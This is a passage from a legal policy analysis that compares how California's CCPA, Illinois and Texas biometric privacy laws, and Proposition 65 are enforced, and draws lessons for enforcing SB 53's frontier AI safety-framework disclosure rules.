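His objection about private suits matters most here. According to Today's General Counsel's *Bill Would Give Californians a Private Right of Action* (2019), Becerra called such suits "a critical adjunct to governmental enforcement" and urged legislators to allow them. Attorneys general do not often ask to share their powers. The letter was partly a budget request backed by a threat, since more money would have met two or three of the objections. But Becerra later helped write a bill that would have let private plaintiffs sue whether or not his budget grew.

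### SB 561

That bill was SB 561, by State Senator Hannah-Beth Jackson. The California Attorney General's *Attorney General Becerra, Senator Jackson Introduce Legislation* (2019) announced it in February 2019. The bill would have let consumers sue over any violation of the CCPA, ended the attorney general's duty to advise individual businesses and removed the 30-day period for correcting violations.

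The office supported it with a forecast from Stacey Schesser, who supervised its privacy lawyers. She told a Senate hearing that her team could prosecute three cases a year after a planned expansion to 23 people, with a proposed budget of $4.7 million. The San Francisco Public Press' *California Attorney General Plans Few Privacy Law Enforcements* (2019) reports that she based this on the hours spent on similar past cases. Her team would also be writing regulations and investigating complaints. Schesser said that Ireland, with about an eighth of California's population, had 140 people enforcing Europe's privacy law.

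An industry survey suggested that the CCPA could affect half a million American companies. If so, at three cases a year, a company's chance of being prosecuted in a given year was about one in 170,000. Nobody knew the true number of companies, and the attorney general's office told the newspaper that it had no list of them.

The California Chamber of Commerce, which later fought over SB 53's penalties, argued that SB 561 broke the bargain behind the CCPA. Legislators had removed a general private right of action from the original draft, and businesses had accepted a complicated new law on the understanding that a regulator would enforce it. The Chamber's Sarah Boot predicted that trial lawyers would test whether companies could comply perfectly with all the law's complexities. Landes and Posner had the same worry about broad rules, and it had some force in 2019 because the regulations that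 would explain the law did not yet exist. An advertising executive said private suits could bankrupt companies whatever their merits. Richard Holober of the Consumer Federation of California replied that class actions would deter companies much more than government penalties would.

The bill was meant to make up for a lack of public money. The Senate Judiciary Committee passed it 6–2, according to the Workplace Privacy Report. The Appropriations Committee then put it in the "suspense file" for bills with a large effect on the state budget. Dorsey's *SB 561 Held in Committee* (2019) records that the committee held it there on May 16 without sending it to the Senate floor, so the bill died.

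### The private right that survived

The CCPA lets consumers sue over a data breach if thieves get certain kinds of unencrypted personal information because the business failed to take reasonable security measures. The original law set statutory damages of $100 to $750 per consumer per incident. It also barred consumers from using the rest of the act as a basis for private suits under other laws. SB 53 has no express bar of this kind.

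Breach claims can involve much larger sums than the attorney general has won under the act. A breach that affected a million Californians could lead to a claim for between $100 million and $750 million. Such cases usually settle for far less, but the risk is large enough to worry a company's board. Legislators had some reason to treat breaches differently. A company normally has to tell people when thieves have taken their data, which gives plaintiffs the knowledge they need to sue. People who opted out of having their data sold may never find out that a company sold it anyway. Victims of incidents reported under SB 53 are in much the same position, because the reports are confidential.

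### A dedicated agency

In November 2020 California voters approved Proposition 24, which amended the CCPA and created the California Privacy Protection Agency, now known as CalPrivacy. The agency has a five-member board and receives $10 million a year from the state, adjusted for the cost of living. It can investigate a company and fine it after an administrative hearing, without going to court. The attorney general kept the power to sue. Proposition 24 also ended the automatic right to correct violations before enforcement, as Becerra had wanted, but did not give consumers the broader right to sue that he had asked for.

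The agency could not enforce the law until July 2023. A trial judge had also ruled that each new regulation became enforceable only a year after it was final, but the agency won its appeal in February 2024, in the state Court of Appeal's *California Privacy Protection Agency v. Superior Court of Sacramento County*. That July, the agency's enforcement chief, Michael Macko, told the board that he had spent the past year building a division from scratch, according to TrueVault's *CPPA Gives Update on Enforcement Efforts*. The agency announced its first fine under the CCPA in March 2025, more than four years after the vote.

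The table shows the main public actions under the CCPA up to early December 2026. All of the attorney general's cases ended in settlements. The figures come from the two offices' announcements and the list of earlier settlements in Lowenstein Sandler (2026).

| Year | Attorney general | Total | CalPrivacy | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2020–21 | None announced | $0 | No enforcement power yet | $0 |
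| 2022 | Sephora, $1.2 million | $1.2 million | No enforcement power yet | $0 |
| 2023 | None announced | $0 | None | $0 |
| 2024 | DoorDash, $375,000; Tilting Point, $500,000 | $875,000 | None under the CCPA | $0 |
| 2025 | Healthline, $1.55 million; Sling TV, $530,000; Jam City, $1.4 million | $3.48 million | Honda, $632,500; Todd Snyder, $345,178; Tractor Supply, $1.35 million | $2.3 million |
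| 2026 | Disney, $2.75 million; General Motors, $12.75 million; Lyft, $1.8 million | $17.3 million | PlayOn, $1.1 million; Ford, $375,703; LocateSmarter, $116,490; FedEx, almost $3 million; Hertz, $1.55 million; Filson, $218,000 | Over $6 million |

The General Motors case is counted among the attorney general's cases, but CalPrivacy and several district attorneys were partners in it (CalPrivacy, 2026). It accounts for more than half of the total the attorney general has won under the act.

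Schesser's forecast of three cases a year was too high. From July 2020 to October 2026 the office announced nine settlements, or about 1.4 a year, and did not reach three in one year until 2025. AdExchanger's *The California Privacy Protection Agency Is ‘Primed And Ready’ For Enforcement* counted two major settlements in the law's first four years.

Settlements are only part of the office's enforcement work. Until 2023 it had to let companies correct a violation before it could sue, and in 2021 it reported that three-quarters of the businesses it had warned made the correction within 30 days. Lowenstein Sandler also lists investigative sweeps, in which the office examined groups of companies together. These covered location data, streaming services, employee information and surveillance pricing (the use of personal data to set individual prices). A warning letter that makes a company obey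 the law may be worth as much as a small fine, at least to the people whose data the company holds.

Enforcement clearly increased in 2025 and 2026, possibly because the automatic right to correct violations had ended, the regulations were finished, and the lawyers had more experience. A second enforcer had also arrived, and people were comparing the two. TrueVault suggested in 2024 that Macko might have been trying to answer concerns that the agency lagged behind the attorney general. Competition may have pushed both offices to do more, but the record isn't enough to separate its effect from the other causes.

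The agency has been most persistent in enforcing a very simple duty under another California law, the Delete Act, which requires data brokers to register with the agency each year. Data brokers are companies that sell information about people they have no direct dealings with. By September 2026 the agency had brought well over a dozen cases against brokers that had not registered. The fines were small. SalesIntel, a Virginia broker with more than 200 million contacts for sale, paid $36,400, and two attorneys handled the matter. An unregistered broker has failed to file a document, much like a retailer with no Supply Chains Act page. The agency keeps the register, collects the fees that fund it and pursues companies missing from it. The attorney general's office also had a list of companies, but it went years without checking their websites.

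The penalties are small for the largest companies. Disney takes in more than $90 billion a year, so its $2.75 million penalty equals about 15 minutes of revenue. The lawyer Daniel Goldberg, quoted in IAPP's *California's attorney general issues largest CCPA fine to date*, said the sum was minor next to the cost of answering the investigation and bringing such a large company into compliance. The settlements also require companies to change their practices. The California Attorney General's *Privacy Rights Can’t Be Left in the Rearview* (2026) says Lyft must let users opt out of the sale of their data inside its app and tell Californians about that right. Lyft's settlement covered claims under both the CCPA and the UCL.

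### What this means for SB 53

Schesser's forecast of 23 people and $4.7 million for three cases works out to about eight people and $1.6 million per case. The Department of Justice estimated in 2025 that it would need eight positions for SB 53. At the forecast rate, eight people could bring one case a year, which would cost more than the maximum penalty for a single violation. The team in Schesser's forecast had other duties, so the cost per case was lower than $1.6 million. But suits against frontier developers could be harder than suits over opt-out buttons, and for years the privacy lawyers did not reach even the forecast rate.

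One case a year would still be a lot for SB 53. With about five large frontier developers, each would have on average a one-in-five chance of being sued in any given year. Under the CCPA, the nine cases in the table for 2026 work out to about one for every 55,000 companies, if the law does cover half a million. The number of companies covered is the biggest difference between SB 53 and the older laws. Much of the trouble with the Supply Chains Act arose because the attorney general's office had to deal with thousands of mostly obscure companies and had a bad list. The large frontier developers are well known, and anyone can check their websites in an afternoon.

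However, the Supply Chains Act also shows that a violation can go unpunished even when anyone can see it, since the missing pages were missing from public websites. Close scrutiny helps only if the attorney general's office acts on the findings, and the office has announced nothing about the Midas Project's complaint over GPT-5.3-Codex. Because there are few potential targets, a frontier developer could also gain a great deal from persuading the attorney general not to sue, whereas no single retailer had much to gain from persuading the office to ignore the Supply Chains Act.

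The rising number of opt-out settlements is a poor guide to whether the attorney general could detect a false AI safety framework, because outsiders can test for many privacy violations. Disney, for example, honored a browser's automatic opt-out signal only on the device that sent it, which an investigator with a Disney account and two devices could discover without a subpoena. No comparable test would reveal that a developer had skipped a biological-weapons evaluation.

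The attorney general's resources may be the most immediate concern. The office gave up on the Supply Chains Act partly because it needed lawyers for fights with the federal government, and California has again been suing the federal government frequently since 2025. When the office gave up, nobody else could enforce the act. The CCPA now has a second enforcer, an agency with its own budget, and in the General Motors case district attorneys from San Francisco, Los Angeles, Napa and Sonoma also joined, according to Pillsbury. Under SB 53, neither the agency nor those district attorneys could sue for the penalty.

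## Biometric privacy in Illinois and Texas

California left enforcement of most of the duties in its supply-chain and privacy laws to public officials, so its record can't show how many more violations private suits would have caught. Comparing Illinois and Texas comes closer to testing this. Both states require a company to inform people and get their consent before recording their fingerprints, voiceprints or face geometry. Illinois lets those people sue a company that doesn't, while Texas leaves enforcement to its attorney general.

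The Texas Legislature's *An Act relating to collection and use of biometric identifiers* took effect in September 2001, seven years before Illinois passed its Biometric Information Privacy Act (BIPA). Some accounts, including The Record's *A long-dormant Texas privacy law is finally being put to use*, date the Texas law to 2009, when it moved to a new chapter of the state's code. The table compares the enforcement clauses in the Illinois General Assembly's *740 ILCS 14/20* and the Texas Legislature's *Business and Commerce Code*.

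| | Illinois | Texas |
|---|---|---|
| Who can sue | Anyone "aggrieved" by a violation | Attorney general |
| Amount per violation | $1,000 if negligent, $5,000 if reckless or intentional, or the actual loss if larger | Up to $25,000 |
| Who receives the money | The plaintiff | The state |
| Fee-shifting | Yes | Not mentioned |
| Court orders | Yes | Not mentioned |

### A thumbprint at Six Flags

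Plaintiffs brought the first suits under BIPA in 2015, seven years after it passed, and Illinois courts then disagreed about whether someone could sue without having lost anything.

The case that settled whether a violation alone is enough to sue began in 2014, when 14-year-old Alexander Rosenbach scanned his thumb to activate a season pass during a school trip to a Six Flags amusement park. Six Flags hadn't told him or his mother in writing why it was collecting the print or how long it would keep it. The family alleged no injury beyond the violation itself, and Six Flags argued that they therefore couldn't sue.

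The Illinois Supreme Court rejected that argument in *Rosenbach v. Six Flags Entertainment Corp.* (2019). BIPA doesn't define "aggrieved", so the court used its 1913 definition, under which a person is aggrieved when someone invades their legal rights. It also compared BIPA with other Illinois statutes, including the consumer fraud law, which expressly requires private plaintiffs to show actual damage. The court reasoned that legislators knew how to impose that condition and had left it out of BIPA.

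After that ruling, plaintiffs needed to show only that a company had scanned a group of people without the required notice and consent. Plaintiffs have filed well over a thousand suits under BIPA, many of them against employers whose workers clock in with a fingerprint. The law firm Perkins Coie notes that the defendants range from "mom-and-pop" shops to multinational corporations.

*Rosenbach* would help plaintiffs much less with a missing AI safety framework, because a developer owes that framework to the public in general. BIPA contains a similar duty, which requires companies to publish a policy on how long they keep biometric data. In *Bryant v. Compass Group* (2020), a worker sued over a vending machine that took payment by fingerprint. The Seventh Circuit, the federal appeals court for Illinois and two neighboring states, held that she had standing in federal court over the missing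 consent, because it concerned her own fingerprint, but not over the missing policy, because the company owed that duty to the public. She could still take the second claim to an Illinois state court, where the federal standing rule doesn't apply. Even a frontier AI statute with a private right of action might therefore leave plaintiffs dependent on state courts.

### What Facebook's users received

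Facebook launched a tool in 2010 that recognized faces in photos and suggested whom to tag. Illinois users sued in 2015. According to the law firm Thompson Coburn, the court rejected a proposed $550 million settlement, and the case settled for $650 million in February 2021.

The class had about 6.9 million members. About 1.6 million of them filed claims, and each received roughly $400. The judge awarded the lawyers $97.5 million, or 15 percent of the settlement. Landes and Posner expected class members with small claims to get little or nothing, and $400 is well above that for a claim over a photo-tagging feature. But more than three-quarters of the class received nothing because they never filed a claim. The total settlement was less than a tenth of the $6.9 billion that the class could have sought at $1,000 per member.

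The settlement may also have changed Facebook's behavior. EFF, a digital rights group, points out that in November 2021, months after agreeing to pay its Illinois users, the company announced it would shut down its face recognition tool and delete more than a billion face templates. Those templates came from users far beyond Illinois. Facebook had other reasons to give up face recognition, including years of bad press and a $5 billion privacy settlement with the Federal Trade Commission.

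### Seventeen billion dollars for fingerprints

BIPA's damages apply to "each violation", but the statute originally didn't explain how to count violations when a company scanned the same person repeatedly. White Castle, a hamburger chain, used fingerprint scans to give workers such as Latrina Cothron access to their pay stubs and computers. In her case against the company, the Illinois Supreme Court ruled 4–3 that every scan or transmission without consent gives rise to a separate claim (Illinois State Bar Association, *Cothron v. White Castle System, Inc*, 2023).

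White Castle estimated that damages for up to 9,500 workers could exceed $17 billion, about $1.8 million per worker. It called this "annihilative liability", according to Insurance Journal's *Illinois Supreme Court* (2023). The majority answered that judges can choose whether to award damages under BIPA, and that legislators should deal with any excess. The court saw no sign in the act that legislators intended to authorize "the financial destruction of a business" (quoted in JD Supra's *BIPA Cases*).

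Judges' discretion over damages makes the worst outcome unlikely, but a defendant can't be sure of avoiding it before trial. In 2022, the railroad BNSF lost the first BIPA jury trial, which concerned fingerprint scans of 45,600 truck drivers. The judge set damages at $228 million, or $5,000 per driver, then ordered a new trial on the amount because the award was discretionary. BNSF settled for $75 million.

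Illinois legislators amended the act in August 2024, as the court had invited them to do. Under the amended act, a company that repeatedly collects the same biometric data from the same person by the same method commits one violation, and the person can recover only once. A similar limit applies to repeated disclosures to the same recipient. White Castle's maximum liability under the new rule would be $47.5 million, or $9.5 million if it had been only negligent. It settled in 2024 for about $9.4 million.

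The amendment didn't specify whether it applied to cases already filed. According to an article on Mondaq, one worker in *Clay v. Union Pacific* could claim up to $5,000 for one scan if it did, or up to $7.5 million for 1,500 scans if it didn't. At least three federal trial courts and several state courts had ruled that the old rule still governed earlier cases. The Seventh Circuit disagreed on April 1, 2026, according to the Illinois State Bar Association's summary, *Clay v. Union Pacific Railroad Company* (2026).

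The Seventh Circuit applied an Illinois rule that changes to remedies apply to pending cases but changes to substantive rights don't. It treated the amendment as a change in remedy because legislators had rewritten the section on damages and left alone the one that tells companies what they must do, according to Sidley's *Seventh Circuit Limits Potential Damages Under BIPA, Holds 2024 Amendment Applies Retroactively* (2026). Thompson Coburn noted after the ruling that Illinois appellate courts had not yet addressed the question, and the Illinois Supreme Court could still reject the federal court's reading of state law. Law360's *Biggest Illinois Decisions Of 2026* (2026) reports that experts expect settlements to shrink anyway.

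Even with the amendment, a company with millions of users can face very large damages. In June 2026 a federal judge let a class action over face scans in Apple's Photos app go ahead (Bilyk, 2026, *Apple can’t shake huge class action over Photos face scans*). The Seventh Circuit then refused to hear Apple's appeal against class certification. *Apple faces $32.5bn Illinois lawsuit over iPhone face scans* (Young, 2026) puts the potential damages at up to $32.5 billion. At $5,000 per person, that total would cover 6.5 million people, about half the population of Illinois, each counted once.

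Damages could multiply in the same way under an AI disclosure law if it let every user of a chatbot sue for a fixed sum over a false safety framework. With 10 million users in a state and $1,000 each, a company would owe up to $10 billion for one false sentence. Legislators could avoid this by capping total damages for each document, as Congress did for class actions under the Truth in Lending Act.

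### Twenty years without a case in Texas

The Texas bill attracted almost no controversy in 2001. The House Research Organization's *Regulating the collection and use of biometric identifiers* (2001), an analysis for state legislators, lists a single witness, from the Compaq Computer Corporation, who supported it. The analysis also reports opponents' argument that the bill protected privacy too little because, for example, a company could still refuse to serve customers who wouldn't give a fingerprint. It records no argument from either side about who would enforce the law.

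No attorney general publicly enforced Texas's biometric privacy law until February 2022, when Ken Paxton sued Meta over Facebook's photo-tagging tool. Keller Postman, a law firm that Paxton hired for the case, also describes the suit as the first attempt to enforce the law.

Texans couldn't do much about the delay. The statute says the attorney general "may bring an action", without the word "only" that appears in SB 53. But it gives nobody else a right to the penalty, and the Texas Attorney General's *Texas Capture Or Use Of Biometric Identifier Act* claims exclusive authority to enforce it. A 2023 bill in the Texas Legislature would have let any affected individual sue for the same $25,000, making Texas far more generous to plaintiffs than Illinois, but the current law doesn't include that change.

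Paxton filed the suit on the first day of early voting in his party's primary and announced it in a town that one of his main challengers represented in Congress, according to The Texas Tribune. Paxton said the penalties could reach hundreds of billions of dollars. Penalties counted per user can become as absurdly large as statutory damages, but a single official decides how much to seek.

Meta settled with Texas in July 2024 for $1.4 billion, payable over five years. According to The Texas Tribune (2024), Meta agreed to notify the attorney general of current or planned activities that might fall under the state's biometric laws, and the two sides have 60 days to try to resolve any objection Texas raises. EFF noted that the settlement let Meta keep any models it had trained on Texans' faces, although the state had originally asked the court to make Meta destroy them. Tech Policy Press judged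 that the terms made a similar penalty against Meta unlikely in the future.

Paxton sued Google in October 2022, and in May 2025 Google agreed to pay $1.375 billion. Bloomberg Law's *Google to Pay Texas $1.4 Billion to End Privacy Cases* (2025) reports that the money also settled claims about location tracking and search history, so only part of it resulted from the biometric law. Google had won two appellate rulings in January 2025. One court ruled that the state couldn't sue Google in Texas over location and search data, and another allowed Google to question the state under oath about its allegations.

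### Lawyers on a share of the recovery

Paxton ran both cases with private law firms on contingency, so the firms were paid only if the state won money. This arrangement gives a public office more staff without a bigger budget, easing the main shortage that California's attorneys general have complained of.

Bloomberg Law's *Keller Postman, McKool Smith Bill Texas $136 Million in Meta Win* (2024) reports that Keller Postman spent about 28,000 hours on Texas's case against Meta, and that McKool Smith, the other firm, spent about half as many. At 2,000 hours a year, the total is about 21 years of work for one lawyer. The eight people California's Department of Justice wanted for SB 53 would need more than two and a half years to do as much, even if all of them were lawyers working on nothing else.

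The firms' contracts paid them a percentage of the settlement or four times their normal hourly fees, whichever was less. The Texas Tribune and ProPublica found that Keller Postman could have claimed up to 11 percent of the Meta settlement, or $154 million, but billed $97 million. Bloomberg Law's *Norton Rose Fulbright Bills Texas $156 Million in Google Win* (2026) attributes $77.3 million of the firm's Google bill to the biometric case.

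One of Keller Postman's partners, Zina Bash, had worked for Paxton as a senior lawyer. According to the investigation, a six-and-a-half-hour day of her work would have cost the state $641 when she was on its payroll, but now cost $24,570. At her old rate, all 42,000 hours on the Meta case would have cost about $4 million, compared with the $136 million in fees. That estimate leaves out overheads and the risk of losing that the firms took on, and it assumes the state could have found enough good lawyers at that price.

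Paxton told legislators that technology companies' resources would swamp most legal teams. His critics replied that his office had more than 700 lawyers. Senator John Cornyn, a former Texas attorney general whom Paxton was challenging for his Senate seat, blamed the shortage on Paxton himself. In 2020 seven senior advisers had reported Paxton to the FBI over suspected bribery, and the accusers in his office then quit or lost their jobs, including the head of civil litigation. (The federal investigation led to no charges, and the state senate acquitted Paxton after his impeachment.)

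An attorney general can also use contingency contracts to reward friends and supporters. Texas doesn't require competitive bids for them, and the investigation found that Paxton had hired the lawyer who defended him at his impeachment trial, as well as firms whose lawyers had donated to his campaigns. An earlier attorney general, Dan Morales, went to prison on corruption charges related to an attempt to steer tobacco settlement money to a friend. Florida limits this risk by requiring a written justification, requiring bids for most contracts, and capping the fee at $50 million.

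Private firms may also care more about the money than about the company's conduct. Darren McCarty, the former head of civil litigation in Paxton's office, made that argument, and the Google cases give it some support. Google's spokesperson said the Texas settlement would impose no new restrictions on its practices. In 2022, 40 states settled with Google over location tracking for much less, about $392 million, but their agreement limited how it could share location data and required an annual compliance report.

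California and New York could also hire firms on contingency for frontier AI cases, but this would be a change, since neither state's attorney general signed a contingency contract between 2015 and the 2025 investigation. The size of the penalties is a bigger obstacle. An 11 percent fee on SB 53's $1 million maximum would be $110,000, or about 116 hours of work at a Norton Rose partner's normal rate of $945. A firm would want dozens of violations before it took the case.

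### Comparing the two records

The Facebook tool is the closest comparison because the suits in both states concerned the same conduct by the same company. Google also settled an Illinois class action over face recognition in its photo app for $100 million in 2022.

| | Illinois | Texas |
|---|---|---|
| First suits | 2015 | 2022 |
| Time since the law took effect | 7 years | 20 years |
| Time since Facebook launched its tool | 5 years | 12 years |
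| Defendants | Small shops, employers, technology companies | Meta and Google |
| Facebook or Meta settlement | $650 million | $1.4 billion |
| The same, per resident in 2020 | $51 | $48 |
| Google settlement | $100 million | $1.375 billion, including other privacy claims |
| Lawyers' share in the Facebook or Meta case | 15% | About 10% |
| Who received the rest | Class members who filed claims | The state |

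Texas won the larger sums, but it has more than twice as many people. The two Facebook settlements were worth almost the same per resident, and the Illinois money arrived three years earlier. The states differed most in how many companies were sued. A Texas employer with an illegal fingerprint clock had little reason to fear a suit from Attorney General Paxton, while a similar employer in Illinois might have faced a ruinous class action.

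That gap matters less than it seems for frontier AI. Texas pursued two of the richest companies in the world, and all the large AI developers are rich or famous enough to interest an ambitious attorney general. The delay is more worrying, because a false safety framework could cause most of its harm long before a suit that comes twelve years late.

### Reasons to doubt the comparison

The twenty years without enforcement in Texas exaggerate how slow its attorneys general were. Few companies scanned faces or fingerprints on a large scale in 2001, so for years there may have been little to enforce. Measuring from the launch of Facebook's tool is fairer, though Texas still took more than twice as long as Illinois.

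Party explains little of the delay in Texas, although the two states' politics differ. Republicans held the Texas attorney general's office throughout, and Paxton had been in it for seven years before he sued Meta. Either his willingness to sue or his office's ability to do so had changed. He had started signing contingency contracts in 2020, and he was in a contested primary when he sued.

He could also copy the Illinois cases. His complaint against Meta mentioned the $650 million settlement, as Thompson Coburn points out, and he sued Google the same year it settled in Illinois. By then the private plaintiffs had spent years establishing how Facebook's tool worked and had shown that the company would pay a large sum to avoid a trial. Texas's $1.4 billion settlement is therefore weak evidence of what an attorney general can do alone, and may be better evidence that private suits make public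 ones cheaper.

Texas also has a weak claim to having changed Facebook's behavior, because Facebook announced the end of its tool three months before Paxton sued. But an unenforced law can still change behavior. When Google released a feature in 2018 that matched users' selfies with faces in paintings, it withheld the feature from users in Texas as well as Illinois, although Texas had never publicly enforced its law. Google's lawyers evidently took the penalty of $25,000 per violation seriously, and large AI developers have similarly careful lawyers.

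Paxton's office has since become more active. Faegre Drinker (2024) describes a privacy enforcement initiative he announced shortly before the Meta settlement. Texas legislators narrowed the biometric law, which since January 2026 has exempted the development and training of AI systems unless someone uses the system to identify a specific individual.

New York and Illinois, like California, don't allow private suits over frontier AI disclosures, so an attorney general who enforces SB 53 can't wait for private plaintiffs there to do the groundwork. Any private case that uncovers a false framework will have to be brought under some other law.

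## Private enforcement of California's Proposition 65

California's Proposition 65 lets anyone sue over a missing warning about a toxic chemical, even if they never bought the product, whereas Illinois lets people sue over their own biometric data, such as fingerprints and face scans. Proposition 65 is a useful model for AI disclosure laws because a missing safety framework rarely injures anyone in particular.

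Voters approved Proposition 65 in November 1986. According to the Assembly Committee on Environmental Safety and Toxic Materials' *AB 2577* (2026), the initiative declared that state agencies had failed to protect people adequately from hazardous chemicals. This is probably why its drafters didn't leave enforcement to officials alone. A business with at least ten employees must give a "clear and reasonable" warning before it knowingly exposes anyone to a chemical on the state's list. The list has about 900 chemicals that cause cancer or reproductive harm.

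### From notice to settlement

CalMatters' *AB 2577* (2026) gives the newest text of the enforcement section. A private case usually goes like this:

1. The enforcer gets evidence, usually a laboratory test that finds a listed chemical in a product.
2. The enforcer sends a notice of the alleged violation to the company, the attorney general and local prosecutors.
3. The enforcer's lawyer attaches a certificate of merit, which states that they have consulted someone with relevant expertise and believe the case is sound. The supporting facts go to the attorney general, who keeps them confidential.
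4. The attorney general and the prosecutors have 60 days to act. If one of them sues and pursues the case diligently, the private enforcer can't sue. If the attorney general thinks the claim has no merit, the office must tell both sides in a letter, but the letter doesn't block the suit.
5. If no prosecutor has sued after 60 days, the enforcer can. The court can order the company to obey the law and impose a civil penalty of up to $2,500 a day for each violation.
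6. The enforcer keeps a quarter of the penalty and the state gets the rest. The company usually pays the enforcer's lawyers too.
7. If the parties settle after the enforcer has sued, a judge must approve the terms. The attorney general can object to them.

Critics call the enforcers "bounty hunters" because of the quarter share. Lawsuits that reward an uninjured plaintiff this way are often called bounty suits. Most cases end before step 5. According to the Environmental Law Institute's *Proposition 65* (2023), companies settle most notices before anyone files a complaint, and no judge reviews those settlements.

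The bounty for a private enforcer can be small. Rulings.law's *Tentative Ruling* (2023) approved a settlement in which a company paid a penalty of $2,850, of which the enforcer kept $712.50. The company paid another $25,260 for the enforcer's legal fees and costs.

### Who collects the money

Private enforcers sent 4,138 notices in 2023, then a record, and the National Law Review found that only 67 enforcers were responsible. It later reported that the number of notices passed 5,000 in 2025. Greenberg Traurig's *Proposition 65 in 2026* (2026) counted more than 2,600 in roughly the first half of 2026.

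The California Attorney General's list of *Annual Settlement Reports* has no summary newer than 2019, so later totals come from groups that cite the office's data. *Proposition 65* (2025), a paper by the California Chamber of Commerce (CalChamber), reports more than 1,300 settlements in 2024 totaling $101.5 million, about twice the dollar total for 2023. The average settlement was about $78,000, up from about $30,000 in 2022. A few very large settlements could explain much of that increase. CalChamber blames bounty hunters for the total, but the office's summaries also include the attorney general's own settlements.

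Legal fees and costs made up about 82 percent of payments in 2022, based on the Environmental Law Institute's figures. The California Attorney General's *Proposition 65 Settlement Executive Summary 2018* breaks down an earlier year in more detail. The table shows the four groups with the most settlements, plus the Center for Environmental Health, the nonprofit that collected the most money.

| Enforcer, 2018 | Settlements | Total | Average | Share for legal fees and costs |
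|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clients of Brodsky & Smith | 147 | $2.9 million | $20,000 | 92% |
| Clients of the Chanler Group | 136 | $3.5 million | $26,000 | 88% |
| Ecological Alliance | 125 | $1.7 million | $14,000 | 93% |
| Shefa LMV | 79 | $1.4 million | $17,000 | 85% |
| Center for Environmental Health | 56 | $7.3 million | $130,000 | 70% |
| All enforcers | 829 | $35.2 million | $42,000 | 77.5% |

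The four busiest groups made 59 percent of the settlements. Civil penalties totaled about $6 million, and the enforcers' quarter share was about $1.5 million, compared with $27.3 million for legal fees and costs. A legislature that abolished their share of penalties but kept fee-shifting would leave most of the incentive to sue in place.

Companies usually pay far less than the maximum penalty under Proposition 65. One violation that lasts a year could in theory cost $912,500, close to SB 53's limit of $1 million, but the average penalty in 2018 was about $7,300 per settlement.

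### Safer products and needless warnings

A company can avoid putting a cancer warning on its product by removing the chemical that requires it. The Senate Judiciary Committee's *AB 2577* (2026) quotes a letter in which Attorney General Rob Bonta credits enforcement with significantly reducing exposure to lead and other toxic chemicals in infant formula, children's jewelry, artificial turf and other products. His praise is more convincing because he was then asking legislators for tighter control over private enforcers.

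*Informing Californians' Choices and Reducing Chemical Exposures*, a page by OEHHA, the state agency that runs the Proposition 65 program, cites a study that found manufacturers had replaced or reduced listed chemicals because of the law. In another study, companies in many industries told interviewers that they often reformulated products to avoid listed chemicals. More than half of the manufacturers that reformulated products for California also sold the new versions in other states.

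These studies credit the law as a whole, and some companies changed their products without being sued. Still, private enforcers make most of the threats to sue. The attorney general's office appears in only one of the 829 settlements from 2018.

The same system produces many weak cases. The Assembly Committee on Judiciary's *AB 2577* (2026) describes the law as "plagued with abuse" by people seeking quick settlements and ample fees, although it accepts that the suits involve actual violations. In 2024 one enforcer sent 143 notices to restaurants in Santa Monica that allegedly lacked the required warnings. National Law Review reported that five of these cases had ended with payments of $500 each.

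Companies settle partly because the burden of proof shifts to them. Once the enforcer shows that people are exposed to a listed chemical, the company has to prove that the exposure is too low to need a warning. CalChamber argues that this proof is so technical and expensive that companies settle or put warnings on products that don't need them. Shoppers who see warnings everywhere then ignore the ones that matter. CalChamber represents the businesses that get sued, but its account fits the settlement figures, since a $14,000 settlement costs less than almost any defence.

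A settlement can also leave the public worse off. In 2024 a private enforcer and Bumble Bee Foods agreed to terms that, according to the attorney general, allowed mercury exposure to increase without a warning. The court approved the settlement over his objection. In a 2014 case, a judge wrote in a tentative ruling that the legal fees "appear to be excessive" but then approved them.

Bonta sponsored AB 2577 in response, and it became law in September 2026. From January 1, 2027, a judge will have to find that a settlement benefits the public before approving it. If the attorney general objects only to the fees and the judge agrees, the judge can approve the rest of the settlement and decide the fees separately. The judge couldn't do this before, so a dispute over fees could delay a warning. The new requirements don't apply to settlements made before a suit is filed.

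### The First Amendment rulings

Acrylamide forms when people bake, fry or roast some foods, such as bread, potatoes and nuts. It is on the state's list, and private enforcers sent more than 500 notices about it. But scientists disagree about whether acrylamide in food causes cancer in people. CalChamber sued the attorney general in 2019, arguing that the state was forcing companies to make a misleading statement.

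The government can generally require a business to disclose uncontroversial facts. In 2021 a federal judge temporarily blocked new acrylamide suits because the state hadn't shown that its standard warning met this test. A company could write a more careful warning, but the judge found that it might then face a "heavy litigation burden," as quoted in BCLP's *Ninth Circuit Upholds The Injunction Against New Cal Prop 65 Acrylamide Cases*. The Ninth Circuit upheld the order in 2022.

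In May 2025 the trial court permanently barred the attorney general and private enforcers from requiring acrylamide warnings on food. National Law Review's *Your Proposition 65 2025 “Wrapped”* (2026) reports that the attorney general appealed that June and that the parties had scheduled mediation for February 2026.

The next dispute concerned diethanolamine (DEA), an ingredient in some cosmetics. Private enforcers filed more than 100 suits over it in 2025. A cosmetics trade group then sued Bonta, arguing that the state had based the warning on a single study of mice unusually prone to cancer, according to Arnold & Porter's *Federal Court Permanently Enjoins Prop 65 Cancer Warnings for DEA in Cosmetics* (2026). In June 2026 Bonta conceded that the warning violated the First Amendment. An attorney general with exclusive power to enforce the law could have chosen not to bring DEA cases, but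 stopping the private suits under Proposition 65 required a federal judgment.

### Analysis: a private notice under SB 53

SB 53 has no procedure like Proposition 65's. A comparable provision would let anyone send a notice about an SB 53 violation, sue after 60 days if the attorney general hadn't sued, and keep a quarter of the penalty.

Under a frontier AI law modeled on Proposition 65, a watchdog group would probably send the first notice. The Midas Project could have sent its February complaint about GPT-5.3-Codex as a notice, with a certificate from a lawyer who had consulted an expert on model evaluations. Plaintiffs' firms would follow if the fees were high enough, and a rival developer could also send a notice unless the law excluded competitors.

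What these groups could prove would depend on the violation:

| Violation | Evidence available to an outsider |
|---|---|
| No published framework | The developer's website |
| A required topic missing from the framework | The framework, unless the developer redacted that part |
| A broken promise in the framework | Sometimes the developer's own safety reports, as in the GPT-5.3-Codex dispute |
| An invented test | Almost nothing, unless an employee talks |
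| An unreported incident | Perhaps the harm, but not whether the state received a report |

An incomplete framework would be one of the easier cases, because anyone can check whether it mentions all ten required topics. It would be harder to show that a paragraph about outside assessors is too vague, because the law lets the developer decide most of the content. A notice alleging that a developer reported a test it never ran would usually fail at the certificate stage, because an honest lawyer would have no facts to put in the certificate. A Proposition 65 enforcer can buy a can of tuna and send it to a laboratory, but testing a released model wouldn't prove that its developer had skipped a test.

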